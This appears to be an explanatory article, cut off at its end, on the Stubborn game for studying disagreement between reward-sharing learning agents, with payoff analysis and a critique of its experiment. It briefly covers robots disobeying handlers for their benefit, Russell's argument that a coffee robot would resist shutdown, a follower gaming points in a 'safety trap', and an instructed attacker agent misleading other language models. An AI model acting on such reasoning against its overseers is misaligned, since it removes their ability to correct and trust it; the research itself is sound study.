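# Stubborn: a game for studying stubbornness between AI agents that share the same reward

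## The problem: agents that want the same thing and still disagree

Stubborn is a two-player computer game for studying disagreement between artificial agents that always receive the same reward. The players have to settle on one of two rewards, but each sees only its own rough estimates of what the rewards are worth, so they can favour different ones. Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky described the game and a first experiment with it in *Stubborn* (2023). In the experiment, the longer one agent held out for its choice, the more likely its partner became to give way, even when the partner's own estimates favoured the other reward. The researchers call the result preliminary.

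### How agents learn from reward

The game belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, which researchers call an agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent observes. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Suppose an agent can press a left button worth 8 points or a right button worth 3. It may press each half the time at first, but after many rounds of training it will nearly always press the left one. When researchers write that an agent "wants" a reward, they usually mean only that training has pushed its policy towards actions that produce the reward.

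Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learning agents into the same environment. This makes learning harder because the value of an agent's action depends on what the others do, and they are still learning too. For example, an agent that has learned to hold out against a partner that always gives way will do badly once the partner stops giving way.

In a fully cooperative game, every player always receives the same reward, and researchers call the players' incentives aligned. Stubborn is fully cooperative. Both agents earn the same reward on each turn, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

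### The dog that will not move

Agents with aligned incentives can still disagree, and Rachum and colleagues explain why with the example of a guide dog. A blind person walking down a street with the dog wants to go on, but the dog blocks the way because a vehicle is passing or something obstructs the path entirely. The person pleads and pushes. The person cannot see the obstacle and the dog cannot describe it, so on this account the person can only find out how serious it is by pushing harder and observing how far the dog will go in resisting. The paper describes the struggle as frustrating for both, but also as a way for them to communicate.

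The handler can learn about danger from the dog's resistance only if two conditions hold. First, the dog must resist more when the danger is greater. If it blocked the way equally hard for a puddle and a lorry, the handler couldn't tell which was ahead. Second, the dog must want what the handler wants. If it sometimes refused to move because it had smelled food, a long refusal would be weak evidence of danger. A fully cooperative game guarantees the second condition, but the agents may or may not learn to meet the first.

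Real guide dogs refuse in this way. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a study of whether the four-legged robot Spot could serve as a guide, gives a speeding car and a sudden drop as examples of things a dog may notice but its handler may not.

### Intelligent disobedience

This behaviour is called intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky had worked on it for some time before Stubborn. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) use the term for cases in which a guide dog, trained to be helpful, does the opposite of what its handler told it to do because it is trying to make a better choice. Mirsky and Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, wanted researchers to build a robot that could replace or surpass such a dog. In their main example, the handler wants to cross a road and does not know that a car is coming. The handler says "hop up",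 the usual command for getting a stalled dog to move, but the robot should stay where it is even if the handler insists.

Mirsky and Stone split the robot's task into five steps:

1. Global objectives: the robot has to understand standing aims, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it has to work out what the handler wants now, for instance to reach a certain shop.
3. Plan recognition: it has to infer how the handler means to get there, for instance by which crossing.
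4. Consistency check: it has to judge whether the instruction conflicts with the standing aims.
5. Mediation: if there is a conflict, it has to decide what to do, which may mean waiting, leading the handler to another crossing or ignoring the request altogether.

By this standard, a smart wheelchair that only stops its user from hitting a wall does not disobey intelligently, because it does not reason about the user's goal.

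Later in 2021, Mirsky and Stone's *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* placed intelligent disobedience within the wider category of "rebel agents", a term from Coman and Aha's *AI Rebel Agents* (2018). Rebel agents can oppose the goals or plans people assign to them, or the attitudes and behaviour of other agents. They may rebel for selfish reasons, or by accident because they misunderstood a command. Mirsky and Stone reserve "intelligent disobedience" for cases where the robot acts for the handler's benefit and on its own initiative, and where its designers deliberately gave it the ability to disobey.

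Stubborn models only a small part of this. It corresponds roughly to the fifth step, when mediation has turned into a contest of persistence, and it contains no commands. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing mere failure to conform with true disobedience. An agent in Stubborn that holds out against its partner has received no order, so it is more accurately called disagreeing than disobedient. The guide-dog case also differs from the game in what each side knows. The dog knows about the car and the handler does not, whereas the published rules give neither agent more precise estimates than the other.

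Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, distinguishes a guide dog that refuses to cross from one that pulls its handler around an obstacle, briefly taking control of both. An agent in Stubborn can refuse its partner's choice, but it cannot impose its own on a partner that keeps choosing the other reward.

### Different observations and different interests

Most research on conflict between learning agents concerns a different problem, the social dilemma, in which the choice that benefits each individual harms the group. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* introduces it through the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells each choose whether to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying is better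 for each suspect whatever the other does, yet if both testify, each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

DeepMind researchers built versions of such dilemmas that unfold over many actions, which they call sequential social dilemmas. In one, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent from the game. The agents learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce.

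Sharing the reward removes this kind of conflict. Suppose each suspect cared about the total number of years the two of them serve. Together they serve two years if both stay silent, three if one testifies, and four if both testify, so both would stay silent.

In Stubborn, agents can disagree even though they share the same reward. Suppose the left reward is worth 6 points and the right one 7. Agent A estimates them at 7 and 6, and agent B at 4 and 9. A chooses left, B chooses right, and as long as they differ, both receive nothing. If they could average their estimates, they would get 5.5 for left and 7.5 for right, and both would choose right. But they can't exchange estimates, and each sees only which reward the other keeps choosing. Rachum and colleagues write that, unlike in most sequential social dilemmas, the conflict comes from "a divergence of observations rather than motivations".

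A later model of the guide-dog case shows how much a shared reward simplifies the problem. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026), a leader, standing for the handler, proposes actions, and a follower, standing for the dog, obeys or disobeys. Only the follower can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, so information differs here too. But the rewards also differ. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm, while the follower gains a point for each harmful action it blocks and loses one for blocking a harmless action. The follower therefore has a reason to prefer what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations from which the goal is out of reach but the follower can keep earning points by blocking harmful proposals. This motive can't arise in Stubborn, because each turn of disagreement reduces both agents' reward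 by the same amount.

Stubborn refers to social dilemmas in fully cooperative settings, which is a contradiction under the usual definition of a social dilemma. If both agents always receive the same reward, no outcome can benefit one of them and harm the pair. Both agents do face a tension in the game, because they do better with the larger reward but also do better if they agree quickly. "Coordination problem with private information" would be a more exact description, though less vivid.

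The choice of words matters because the paper bases its claim to novelty on there being "little research" into such dilemmas. Agents that share a goal but hold different information were already a familiar subject at the 2023 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), which hosted the Stubborn talk. Its programme lists work on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and a paper on decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of several agents that each see only part of the situation, commonly with one reward for the whole team. The claim is more plausible if it means that few people had measured how long such agents hold out against each other and how their partners respond. Even that is hard to judge from the paper, whose seven references include no survey of cooperative learning.

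### From a coffee robot to a workshop talk

Rachum (2022) recounts in the December issue of his monthly newsletter, *Research update*, that before studying stubbornness he had planned to demonstrate a scenario from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for work on AI safety. Russell's line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" means that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off. Rachum then found that DeepMind researchers had published something similar in 2017. He thought he could still make a better demonstration, but decided that convincing reviewers of that was not worth the trouble.

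Before giving the idea up, Rachum discussed it with Mirsky, who had helped him write his first workshop paper half a year earlier. She said it resembled a subject that interested her, rebellion and disobedience in AI, and described a guide dog whose owner tries to cross a busy street without waiting for the green light. Rachum liked the reversal, in which a dog that has always followed its owner's lead suddenly resists. He set out to recreate the "tug of war" between two learning agents, who would be fighting "because they both want the best result for both of them", and already planned it as a fully cooperative game. The published version keeps the tug of war but drops the reversal, since neither agent starts out following the other.

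In his *Research update* of February 2023, Rachum wrote that he was "a little frustrated" because the agents did not reliably show even behaviour that he considered trivial. He had left the experiment alone for a few weeks to work on another one, but he resolved to get it to show something interesting and to write a two-page paper for a workshop he was helping to organise. He had little time, as the organisers' *Second call CFP for Rebellion and Disobedience in AI* gave 13 February as the extended deadline.

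The paper and the code were public by the end of April. In his *Research update* of April 2023, Rachum was pleased to have his first preprint out, but "not very excited about the Stubborn experiments anymore". He still wanted his listeners to enjoy the workshop talk. In his *Research update* of May 2023, sent three days before the workshop, he reported that he had practised the talk on master's students in Mirsky's laboratory, who liked it but thought he spent slightly too long on motivation.

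The Rebellion and Disobedience in AI workshop took place in London on 30 May 2023, as part of the AAMAS conference. Its call for papers, AAMAS's *RaD-AI23*, aimed to challenge the assumption that a good agent complies with its commands. Rachum and Mirsky, two of the paper's three authors, were on the organising committee with Stone, Briggs and David Aha, but the call promised double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names.

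The organisers of the AAMAS workshop named its sessions after the five steps of intelligent disobedience. The programme lists Stubborn under local objectives, in a session on alignment that began at 10:45. Joel Leibo of DeepMind, one of the invited speakers that afternoon, was lead author of the research on sequential social dilemmas that Rachum and his co-authors contrast with their game. The programme marks several other papers as already accepted by the main conference, but not Stubborn. It is therefore best regarded as a workshop paper, although its citation line refers to the conference proceedings.

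## The rules of the game and when insisting pays

The workshop paper defines Stubborn, a simplified version of the struggle between the guide dog and its handler, in six short rules. Rachum and colleagues write on their code page that the goal of the experiment is to see whether agents can learn to pass each other important information "by fighting with each other".

### The six rules

1. Both agents always receive the same reward.
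2. The game draws two rewards, left and right, between 0 and 10, with every value in that range equally likely. Neither agent sees them. Each agent sees its own estimate of each reward, which equals the true value plus a random error.
3. Each agent sees which moves its partner makes.
4. On every turn, both agents choose left or right at the same time. If they choose the same reward, each receives its true value. If they differ, both receive zero and choose again, until they agree or the episode runs out of turns.
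5. Once they agree, the game draws two new rewards and four new estimates. The turns spent on one pair of rewards form a skirmish.
6. If the agents disagree and then both switch at the same moment, the game picks one of the two rewards at random and gives it to both.

The errors in rule 2 follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so small errors are more common than large ones. The typical error grows with the variance, from about 1.4 points at a variance of 2 to about 2.6 points at a variance of 7.

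Under rule 6, a skirmish ends if both agents switch sides at once. Suppose A has been choosing left and B right. If only A switches, both are on right and the skirmish ends. If both switch, they still disagree, but rule 6 ends the skirmish anyway. Each agent therefore has what Rachum and colleagues call "a surefire way of ending any disagreement immediately", and a dispute goes on only while both insist. Without rule 6, a long skirmish could also result from both agents trying to give way at the same time.

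### One skirmish, turn by turn

Suppose the left reward is worth 6 and the right reward is worth 8. A estimates them at 7.5 and 5, so it favours left. B estimates them at 5.5 and 8.5, so it favours right.

| Turn | A chooses | B chooses | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | 0 |
| 2 | left | right | 0 |
| 3 | right | right | 8 |

The agents end up with the better reward, worth 8 points, but it takes them three turns. They would have earned far more by agreeing on the worse reward, on the left, on turn 1. That would have given them 6 points and two more turns to collect new rewards. An ordinary turn is worth about 5 points, as the next calculations show, so their total over the three turns would have been about 16. Even if A had yielded one turn earlier, the total would have been only about 13.

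This is typical of the game, because the two rewards usually differ by less than the agents lose by taking another turn. The average gap is 3.3 points, and only a quarter of pairs differ by more than 5. So even an agent that knew the true values would usually do better to accept the smaller reward now than to win the larger one a turn later.

### What a turn is worth

The paper gives no benchmarks for good or bad play, so the figures below are calculated from the game's rules. The paper also doesn't state the variance used for its main result. It mentions 2 and 7 as example values of a setting that determines the variance, so the table uses those.

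| How the two agents play | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 3.0 |
| Both always choose left | 5.0 |
| Both open with their higher estimate, and B yields after one disagreement (variance 2) | 5.5 |
| The same, with variance 7 | 4.8 |
| Both know the true rewards | 6.67 |

Random players match on the first turn half the time. After a disagreement, three of the four possible pairs of moves end the skirmish: A switches, B switches, or both do. Their average skirmish lasts one and two thirds turns and yields 5 points, or 3.0 per turn. Agents that always choose left never disagree and receive the average value of the left reward, 5. Agents that know the true values always take the larger reward, which averages 6.67 for two random draws between 0 and 10.

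When agents follow their estimates, their reward per turn depends on how good their final choice is and how often they disagree before reaching it. At variance 2, their opening choices differ in about 19% of skirmishes. Since B always gives way, the pair ends up with A's choice, which is worth 6.51 on average. The average skirmish lasts 1.19 turns, so the pair earns 5.46 per turn. At variance 7, they disagree in 31% of skirmishes and A's choice is worth 6.24, so they earn 4.77 per turn.

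At the higher variance, the agents would earn more by ignoring their estimates and always choosing left. Their estimates still contain useful information, but acting on it leads to so many disagreements that they lose more reward than they gain. The two ways of playing earn the same reward at a variance of about 4.7.

One of the "trivial" behaviours that Rachum could not get the agents to show reliably was opening a skirmish with the reward they estimate to be higher. He expected this in at least 90% of skirmishes, since an agent has heard nothing from its partner yet, but got about 76%. He wondered whether the agents had learned badly or whether he had missed a social dynamic. There could have been one, because an agent's best opening depends on what its partner is likely to choose. If B always chooses left and never gives way, A can do no better than to choose left too, whatever it estimates.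 But poor learning would produce the same result, so it can't be ruled out.

### The value of a convention

"Always left" and "B always yields" are both conventions, shared rules that settle a disagreement without a contest. In October 2022, Rachum had seen how much a convention can help in a game he called musical chairs. Five agents each picked one of five chairs without seeing the others. An agent alone on a chair scored a point, and agents sharing a chair split the point. The average score started at 336, about what random seating would give, and reached a perfect 500 once each agent had settled on a chair of its own, no matter which.

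In Stubborn, too, it doesn't matter which agent yields if their estimates are equally precise. When two such agents disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the convention "B always yields" picks the better reward no more often than a coin toss would. The convention does save time. If every dispute lasted one turn longer, the pair would earn 4.7 instead of 5.5 at variance 2, and 3.9 instead of 4.8 at variance 7.

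A contest could make up for this only by improving the choice, and that would gain little. If each agent learned the other's estimates after a single turn of disagreement, and they then took the reward with the higher average, the pair would earn 5.52 per turn instead of 5.46 at variance 2, and 4.91 instead of 4.77 at variance 7. No contest of persistence could reveal more than those estimates. So under these rules, fighting gives up too much reward for the information it conveys, and agents that open with their estimates would do well to stop after one disagreement.

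Who yields matters more when one agent's estimates are more precise than the other's. If A's estimates have variance 2 and B's have variance 7, the pair earns about 5.2 per turn when B always yields and about 5.0 when A does. Rachum and colleagues had hoped for such a convention in an earlier version of the game, in which the agents differed in precision.

### When one more turn of insisting pays

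A fixed convention makes persistence pointless, but agents that are still learning may not have one. Consider an agent in the middle of a dispute that can either yield now or insist for one more turn and then yield. The choice depends on three quantities:

- p is the chance that the partner yields on this turn.
- V is the value of an ordinary turn, which the pair loses if the dispute goes on.
- g is how much better the agent expects its own choice to be than its partner's, taking into account that the partner disagrees.

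The baseline here is the partner's choice. If the agent yields now and the partner insists, they get the partner's choice, so the gain is zero. If both yield at the same time, rule 6 gives them one of the rewards at random, which is worth g/2 more on average. Yielding now is therefore worth p × g/2.

If the agent insists and the partner yields, they get the agent's choice and gain g. If both insist, they earn no reward that turn, and the agent yields on the next one. They then get the partner's choice a turn late and lose V. The expected gain from insisting is therefore p × g − (1 − p) × V, where p is the probability that the partner yields.

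Insisting is better when p × g/2 is greater than (1 − p) × V, which rearranges to:

**p > V / (V + g/2)**

With V = 5 and g = 5, p must exceed two thirds, so the agent should insist only if it thinks its partner is more than twice as likely to yield as to hold out. With g = 2, p must exceed 0.83. Because g can't be more than 10, an agent with V = 5 should never insist if its partner is less than 50% likely to yield.

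The derivation assumes that a partner who doesn't yield now won't yield on the next turn either. If the partner is just as likely to yield on the next turn, waiting is a little more attractive, and the threshold for V = 5 and g = 5 falls from 0.67 to 0.59.

The condition leaves out the turns the agents have already lost, because those are gone whether the agent yields or not. A long dispute is therefore a reason to yield only if it changes what the agent expects from now on. V depends on how well the pair plays, so better players have more to lose by arguing. At g = 5, the threshold is 0.55 for a pair that earns 3 points per turn and 0.69 for a pair that earns 5.5.

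The condition also explains how insisting could carry information. Rachum and colleagues write that an agent is more tempted to insist when it perceives a bigger difference between the rewards. If only agents with a large g insist, then a partner that insists probably has strong evidence. But this inference works only if p is in a middle range. Against a partner that yields 95% of the time, an agent should insist for an advantage of as little as 0.53 points, so its insistence reveals very little about what it has seen.

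### Why an estimated lead of 5 is not an advantage of 5

The gap between an agent's own estimates overstates g. Suppose an agent estimates that left is 5 points better than right. Large gaps between the true rewards are less common than small ones, so an estimated lead that big is probably partly due to error. Before the partner has moved, the expected advantage is about 4.2 points at variance 2 and 2.9 at variance 7.

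Then the partner chooses right. If the partner opens with its higher estimate, the agent learns that a second set of measurements points the other way, and the expected advantage drops to about 1.7 points at variance 2 and 0.8 at variance 7. With V = 5, the agent should then insist only if the chance that its partner yields is above 0.85 at variance 2 or 0.93 at variance 7, rather than two thirds.

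Game theorists have studied this effect of disagreement in general. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) presents Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, which concerns two rational people who started with the same beliefs and have since learned different things. They may disagree about how likely an event is, and may even know that they disagree. But their opinions can't differ if those opinions are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Hearing that the other person disagrees is evidence that each has to take into account.

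In a related result, such people take turns announcing what they expect some quantity to be, and the others learn something from each announcement about what the speaker knows. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that they can't disagree forever if they start from the same beliefs and update them by the rules of probability. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) restates this result and adds that people who start from different beliefs may disagree forever.

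Both agents in Stubborn face the same distribution of rewards, which resembles the theorem's shared starting point. But an announcement in the theorem states an exact number and carries no penalty, whereas an agent in Stubborn can only repeat "left" or "right", and each repetition during a dispute uses up one of the pair's turns. The agents also don't calculate probabilities. They learn from reward alone, so any tendency to treat a partner's disagreement as evidence has to come from training.

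### Bargaining against a stubborn opponent

Most of the large economics literature on stubbornness concerns people who want different things. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), two agents divide a surplus, and each has some chance of being an inflexible type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational agent can imitate such a type in the hope that the other gives in. If their demands add up to more than the surplus, a war of attrition follows, in which each waits for the other to concede.

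Suppose both sides demand 80%, so whoever concedes gets 20% and the other gets 80%. Abreu and Gul show that in equilibrium each side concedes at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. If a share loses 10% of its value per year of delay, their formula gives a concession rate of about 3.3% per year. At that rate, the chance of gaining 60 percentage points just offsets the loss from delaying the 20% that a side could get by conceding now.

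The condition for insisting in Stubborn has the same form as in the bargaining model, with the chance that the other side yields weighed against the loss from delay. But in Stubborn both agents receive the advantage g, and both lose if the insisting agent is wrong, whereas the 60 points in the bargaining model come out of the opponent's share.

The survey *reputational bargaining* describes a result by Roger Myerson in which one player may be committed to a certain share. If both players are patient, that player gets nearly that share or more, even if the other player is more patient. A reputation for stubbornness is therefore valuable in itself. In Stubborn, the agents share the same reward, so an agent that held out for a reward it believed to be worse would only reduce its own score. It might still insist too often, because it learned poorly or because its partner always gives in, but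 it has no reason to mislead its partner about which reward is better.

A long refusal also has a different effect in Stubborn, where a partner's persistence can change an agent's view of which reward it wants. In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025), stubborn players choose their opening demand but can't concede afterwards, like a political leader who would be hurt too badly at home by backing down. The opponent may concede because it comes to believe that such a player can't, but it still wants the larger share as much as before.

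Stubbornness does waste value in these models, as it does in the game. In one of Sanktjohanser's examples, two players who both demand four fifths of the surplus get an expected payoff of one fifth each, no more than either would have got by conceding at once. Delay uses up the other three fifths. Her rule for simultaneous concessions, which gives each player the average of what it would get by winning and by conceding, also resembles rule 6.

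Some economic models come closer to Stubborn. In *Optimal Deadlines for Agreements*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2009) consider two players who must agree on one of two alternatives. In some states of the world, both would prefer the same alternative if they knew the facts, and in others they would prefer different ones. In a later version of the paper, Damiano and colleagues find that costly delay can lead the players to share more of what they know and so improve the decision. Rachum and his co-authors hoped to see this kind of benefit, but in Damiano and colleagues' model the players' interests sometimes conflict.

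*Time to Decide*, by Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, also shows that groups may delay decisions inefficiently even when their members' interests are perfectly aligned. In their model, finding information takes effort. While the deadline is far off, uninformed members leave the searching to others. As it approaches, informed members stop revealing what they have found so that the others keep searching. Agents in Stubborn receive their estimates without having to search and have no reason to hide them, but they lose time because they have no faster way to share them.

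## What the agents learned and what the measurement shows

Rachum and colleagues trained a pair of agents on the game and report that the agents' reward ended slightly above its starting level. They also report that an agent became less likely to stick to its choice the longer a dispute had lasted, and conclude that agents learn to use a partner's stubbornness as a signal for improving their choices. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because several other things could produce the same decline in stubbornness.

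### The training run

Each agent had its own neural network, so the two could learn different behavior, such as a rule that B always yields. A single network playing both sides could follow that rule only if its input identified which agent it was playing. Both agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, using the implementation in the open-source library RLlib. After each batch of play, PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that a few lucky games don't overturn what the agent has learned.

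Training lasted 5,000 generations, with 40 turns per episode. Rachum and colleagues write that the agents "converge on a reward that's slightly higher than the initial reward", but the text gives no figures.

Under the game's rules, two agents playing at random earn about 120 points in a 40-turn episode, and two that always choose left earn about 200. An untrained network usually picks left and right about equally often. If the run began near random play, a slight improvement would leave the agents well short of what they could have earned by ignoring their estimates and always choosing left. Agents that play this far below their potential may have habits that don't help them, so it is risky to assume that any habit they show serves a purpose.

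### The insistence probability

To measure how one agent's stubbornness affects the other, Rachum and colleagues defined a quantity that they write as ζ, the Greek letter zeta, with the subscripts n and d. It is the probability that an agent chooses left when both of these conditions hold:

- The agent estimates left to be d points better than right.
- The agents have disagreed for the last n turns, with this agent on left and its partner on right.

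For example, when n = 2 and d = 5, the agent might see estimates of 8 for left and 3 for right, and a record of two turns in which it chose left and its partner chose right. If its policy gives left a probability of 0.7, the insistence probability is 0.7, and the agent yields with probability 0.3. At n = 0 there is no dispute yet, so the insistence probability is the chance that the agent first chooses the reward with the higher estimate.

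The researchers put the trained policies into constructed situations, rather than waiting for such disputes to come up in play, and recorded how likely the policies were to choose left. They call this measurement counterfactual. They repeated it in each of the 5,000 training generations, with n from 0 to 4 and d always 5, and averaged the results over all generations. The average fell as n rose, but the text again gives no values.

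Rachum and colleagues constructed situations in which the estimated lead was always 5 points and only the record of the dispute changed, so any difference in behaviour must come from that record. In ordinary play, long disputes may happen mostly when both agents see a large difference between the rewards. Agents in their fourth turn of disagreement would then have stronger reasons to insist than agents in their first, and a simple count of moves would not separate the effect of the dispute's length from that of the strength of the estimates.

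The parts of the record cannot be separated, because under the rules a dispute ends as soon as either agent switches. When the partner has insisted for three turns, the agent has also insisted for three turns, and three turns have passed without reward. The agent may be responding to its partner's persistence, as the paper says, but it may equally be responding to its own persistence or to the passage of time.

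### What a longer dispute could change

Rachum and colleagues add that a conflict's length is proportional to its "sunk opportunity cost", and that the agent uses this length to decide whether to continue. But lost turns are a reason to yield only if they change what the agent can expect from then on.

A long dispute could change what an agent expects of the rewards. If partners hold out longer when they have seen a larger difference between the rewards, each further turn of resistance is evidence that the partner's choice is the better one. The direction of the result fits this interpretation, which is the paper's own. The interpretation would be harder to defend if agents had dug in as disputes went on.

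A longer dispute could also change how likely the partner is to yield, without telling the agent anything about the rewards. Suppose B has a habit of yielding 80% of the time after one turn of disagreement but only 10% of the time after that, and A always expects its own choice to be 5 points better. By the condition for insisting, A needs B to yield with a probability of about two thirds, so A should insist after one turn and yield after two. A's insistence would fall with n even if B's habit had nothing to do with what B had seen.

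Another possible explanation is that the agents had little practice with long disputes. Random players reach a fourth turn of disagreement in fewer than 1% of skirmishes, and players who settle quickly reach it even less often. A network can learn to open with its higher estimate while its behaviour in long disputes stays close to the random 50/50 choice it started with. Its insistence probability would then fall towards 50% as n grows, even though the network never learned to yield. A fall well below 50% would be evidence against this explanation.

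The step from n = 0 to n = 1 is a separate case, because an agent that opens with left isn't insisting on anything. A well-trained agent should become much less sure of its choice at n = 1, since it has just found out that its partner disagrees. If most of the decline came at this step, it would show that agents react to disagreement. The claim about stubbornness depends on the further decline from n = 1 to n = 4.

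### Signalling and listening

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's signals carry information about what it has observed or is doing, from positive listening, in which a signal affects the receiver's behaviour. An agent can signal informatively to a partner that ignores it, so *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) advocates interventions, in which researchers change a message and see whether the other agent's next action changes.

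The insistence probability is an intervention of roughly this kind, and it provides evidence about listening. Signalling would require agents to insist more when they have better evidence. The measure has a subscript, d, for this purpose, but Rachum and colleagues report results only for d = 5. If insistence were no higher at d = 8 than at d = 2, an agent could not infer from its partner's stubbornness how large a difference the partner had seen.

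A harder test would train an agent against a scripted partner that opens with its higher estimate and then tosses a coin each turn to decide whether to yield. The partner's persistence would carry no information, and its chance of yielding would be the same every turn. If the agent still yielded more readily in long disputes, neither the rewards nor the partner's habits could be the reason.

The claim that listening improves the agents' choices is even harder to check because the possible gain is so small. Even a full exchange of estimates after one turn of disagreement would add only about 2 points per episode at a variance of 2 and about 6 at a variance of 7, which is unlikely to show in a reward curve. The researchers would instead have to compare the rewards that agents settled on after long disputes with those they rejected.

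The average also includes policies from the first generations, which had barely learned anything, and it could hide a pattern that appeared early in training and later vanished. The paper does not specify whether the average covers both agents or only one, which matters because separate networks could have learned different behavior, with one agent holding out and the other giving way. It also does not report repeated runs or error bars. Reinforcement learning results often vary with the random start, so a second run might show a steeper decline or none.

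The results do support the narrower claim that, over one training run, an agent that estimated left to be 5 points better was on average less likely to keep choosing left when the record showed a longer dispute. Rachum and colleagues are nearly as cautious in their discussion, writing that stubbornness and yielding were correlated "in a single use case".

### Openings that ignored the estimates

In an early result that disappointed Rachum, agents opened on their higher estimate only about 76% of the time. This is another reason to doubt how well they had learned, since an agent that followed its estimates in half of all skirmishes and tossed a coin in the rest would score 75%.

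Rachum thought a social dynamic might be the cause. If so, it could have been a preference for one side, even a weak one. By calculation from the published rules, two agents that chose left unless right looked about 3 points better would each pick the side they estimated to be better in roughly 76% of skirmishes at a variance of 2. They would also disagree less often than agents that always followed their estimates.

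Comparing how often agents follow their estimates when these favour left and when they favour right could distinguish such a leaning from poor learning. Agents with a leaning would nearly always follow estimates that favoured one side and often ignore those that favoured the other, while agents that had learned badly would probably make mistakes on both sides. The published measurement can't distinguish the two because it covers only situations in which the agent favours left.

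The 76% may not apply to the published agents. Rachum reported it before he went back to the experiment to prepare the paper, and he did not say which version of the rules he was using.

### The handicap experiment

Rachum and colleagues had begun with a more ambitious game, in which one agent estimated the rewards more accurately than the other. A number called a handicap set the variance of each agent's errors, so an agent with a handicap of 2 was more accurate than one with a handicap of 7. In some experiments, both handicaps changed at random from episode to episode, and each agent knew only its own.

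The researchers hoped that agents would learn to use stubbornness to tell each other how good their information was, but the agents did not. The better-informed agent would have insisted on its choice, and its partner would have inferred that the other knew more and yielded whenever they disagreed for the rest of the episode. Both would have received the larger reward more often. Rachum and colleagues leave open that some variation on the idea might work.

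The convention of insisting when well informed and yielding to a stubborn partner would be hard to learn. Insisting is not evidence about an agent's handicap until well-informed agents insist more than badly informed ones, and until then yielding to a stubborn partner brings no benefit. Each agent therefore has to learn its half of the convention before the other half makes it worthwhile. The agents also need some form of memory to carry what they learn from one skirmish to the next, and the paper does not describe how far back an agent could see.

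The reward for succeeding was also small. With handicaps of 2 and 7, a pair earns only about 0.2 points more per turn if the worse-informed agent yields than if the better-informed one does. When handicaps are random, a fixed rule such as "B always yields" would pick the right agent half the time. Knowing who is better informed would add about 0.1 points per turn over such a rule, or 4 points over a 40-turn episode. One extra turn of disagreement loses the pair about 5 points, so two agents that disagreed even once to find out who knew more would lose more than they gained, unless the episodes were longer or the handicaps further apart.

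This makes the negative result less surprising, and it suggests that fighting also lost the agents too much reward in versions other than the published one. It also leaves the project's larger hope unsupported, because the handicap game was the direct test of whether agents could learn from a fight which of them to trust, and they did not learn this.

### The code and its use

Rachum and colleagues released the program under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Their Python package has one command to train the agents and two to redraw the plots of reward and insistence. Readers could get error bars by running the training command several times and comparing the results, and could try other versions of the game by changing the rules in the code.

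No one appears to have published a replication or an extension. The code repository was created on 18 April 2023 and last changed on 4 June, a few days after the workshop, according to a record of it. By February 2025, one user had bookmarked it and nobody had made a public copy to build on, although people can install the package without doing either. Rachum's list of papers contains no sequel.

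### Stubborn language models

Later work on stubborn agents mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and researchers often make the agents stubborn on purpose instead of letting stubbornness develop through training. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) wrote it into the agents' instructions. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one of them, the attacker, received a randomly chosen wrong answer with orders to defend it and rebut the others.

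The attacker often succeeded. In groups of six, 33% of the other agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one when everybody could talk to everybody, and 65% did when all messages passed through the attacker. These figures cover only questions that the other agents all got right without an attacker. Abedini and colleagues found that more stubborn defenders were generally harder to mislead, but they warn that stubbornness also makes it harder for a group to agree.

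Their agents argue in words and differ from those in Stubborn in almost every respect. Still, other agents gave way to the attacker's persistence even though it had no connection with the truth. An agent's yielding to a stubborn partner is therefore poor evidence that the partner's stubbornness carries information.

Stubbornness can also appear in language models without instructions. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and had them choose between red and blue. If all agreed, each earned £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other; otherwise, none earned anything. The researchers counted a move as stubborn when an agent went against the majority of its neighbours. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol made the fewest such moves and reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. Six open models did so in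 165 of 2,160, though the two totals cover different mixes of conditions.

Across all games, agents agreed less when they made more stubborn moves. This is partly true by definition, because agents that keep going against their neighbours are already failing to agree. The insistence probability in Stubborn avoids this problem because the researchers set the length of the dispute before measuring what the agent does next.

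## The place of Stubborn in Rachum's research

Stubborn is part of Rachum's wider programme to make AI safer by improving how agents behave towards each other. His strategy is to apply lessons from animal and human societies to artificial agents. In *First research update!*, Rachum (2022) first described the work to 114 subscribers from Google, which he had left four days earlier, as "using machine learning to understand our society", rather than as safety research.

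### The argument from human teams

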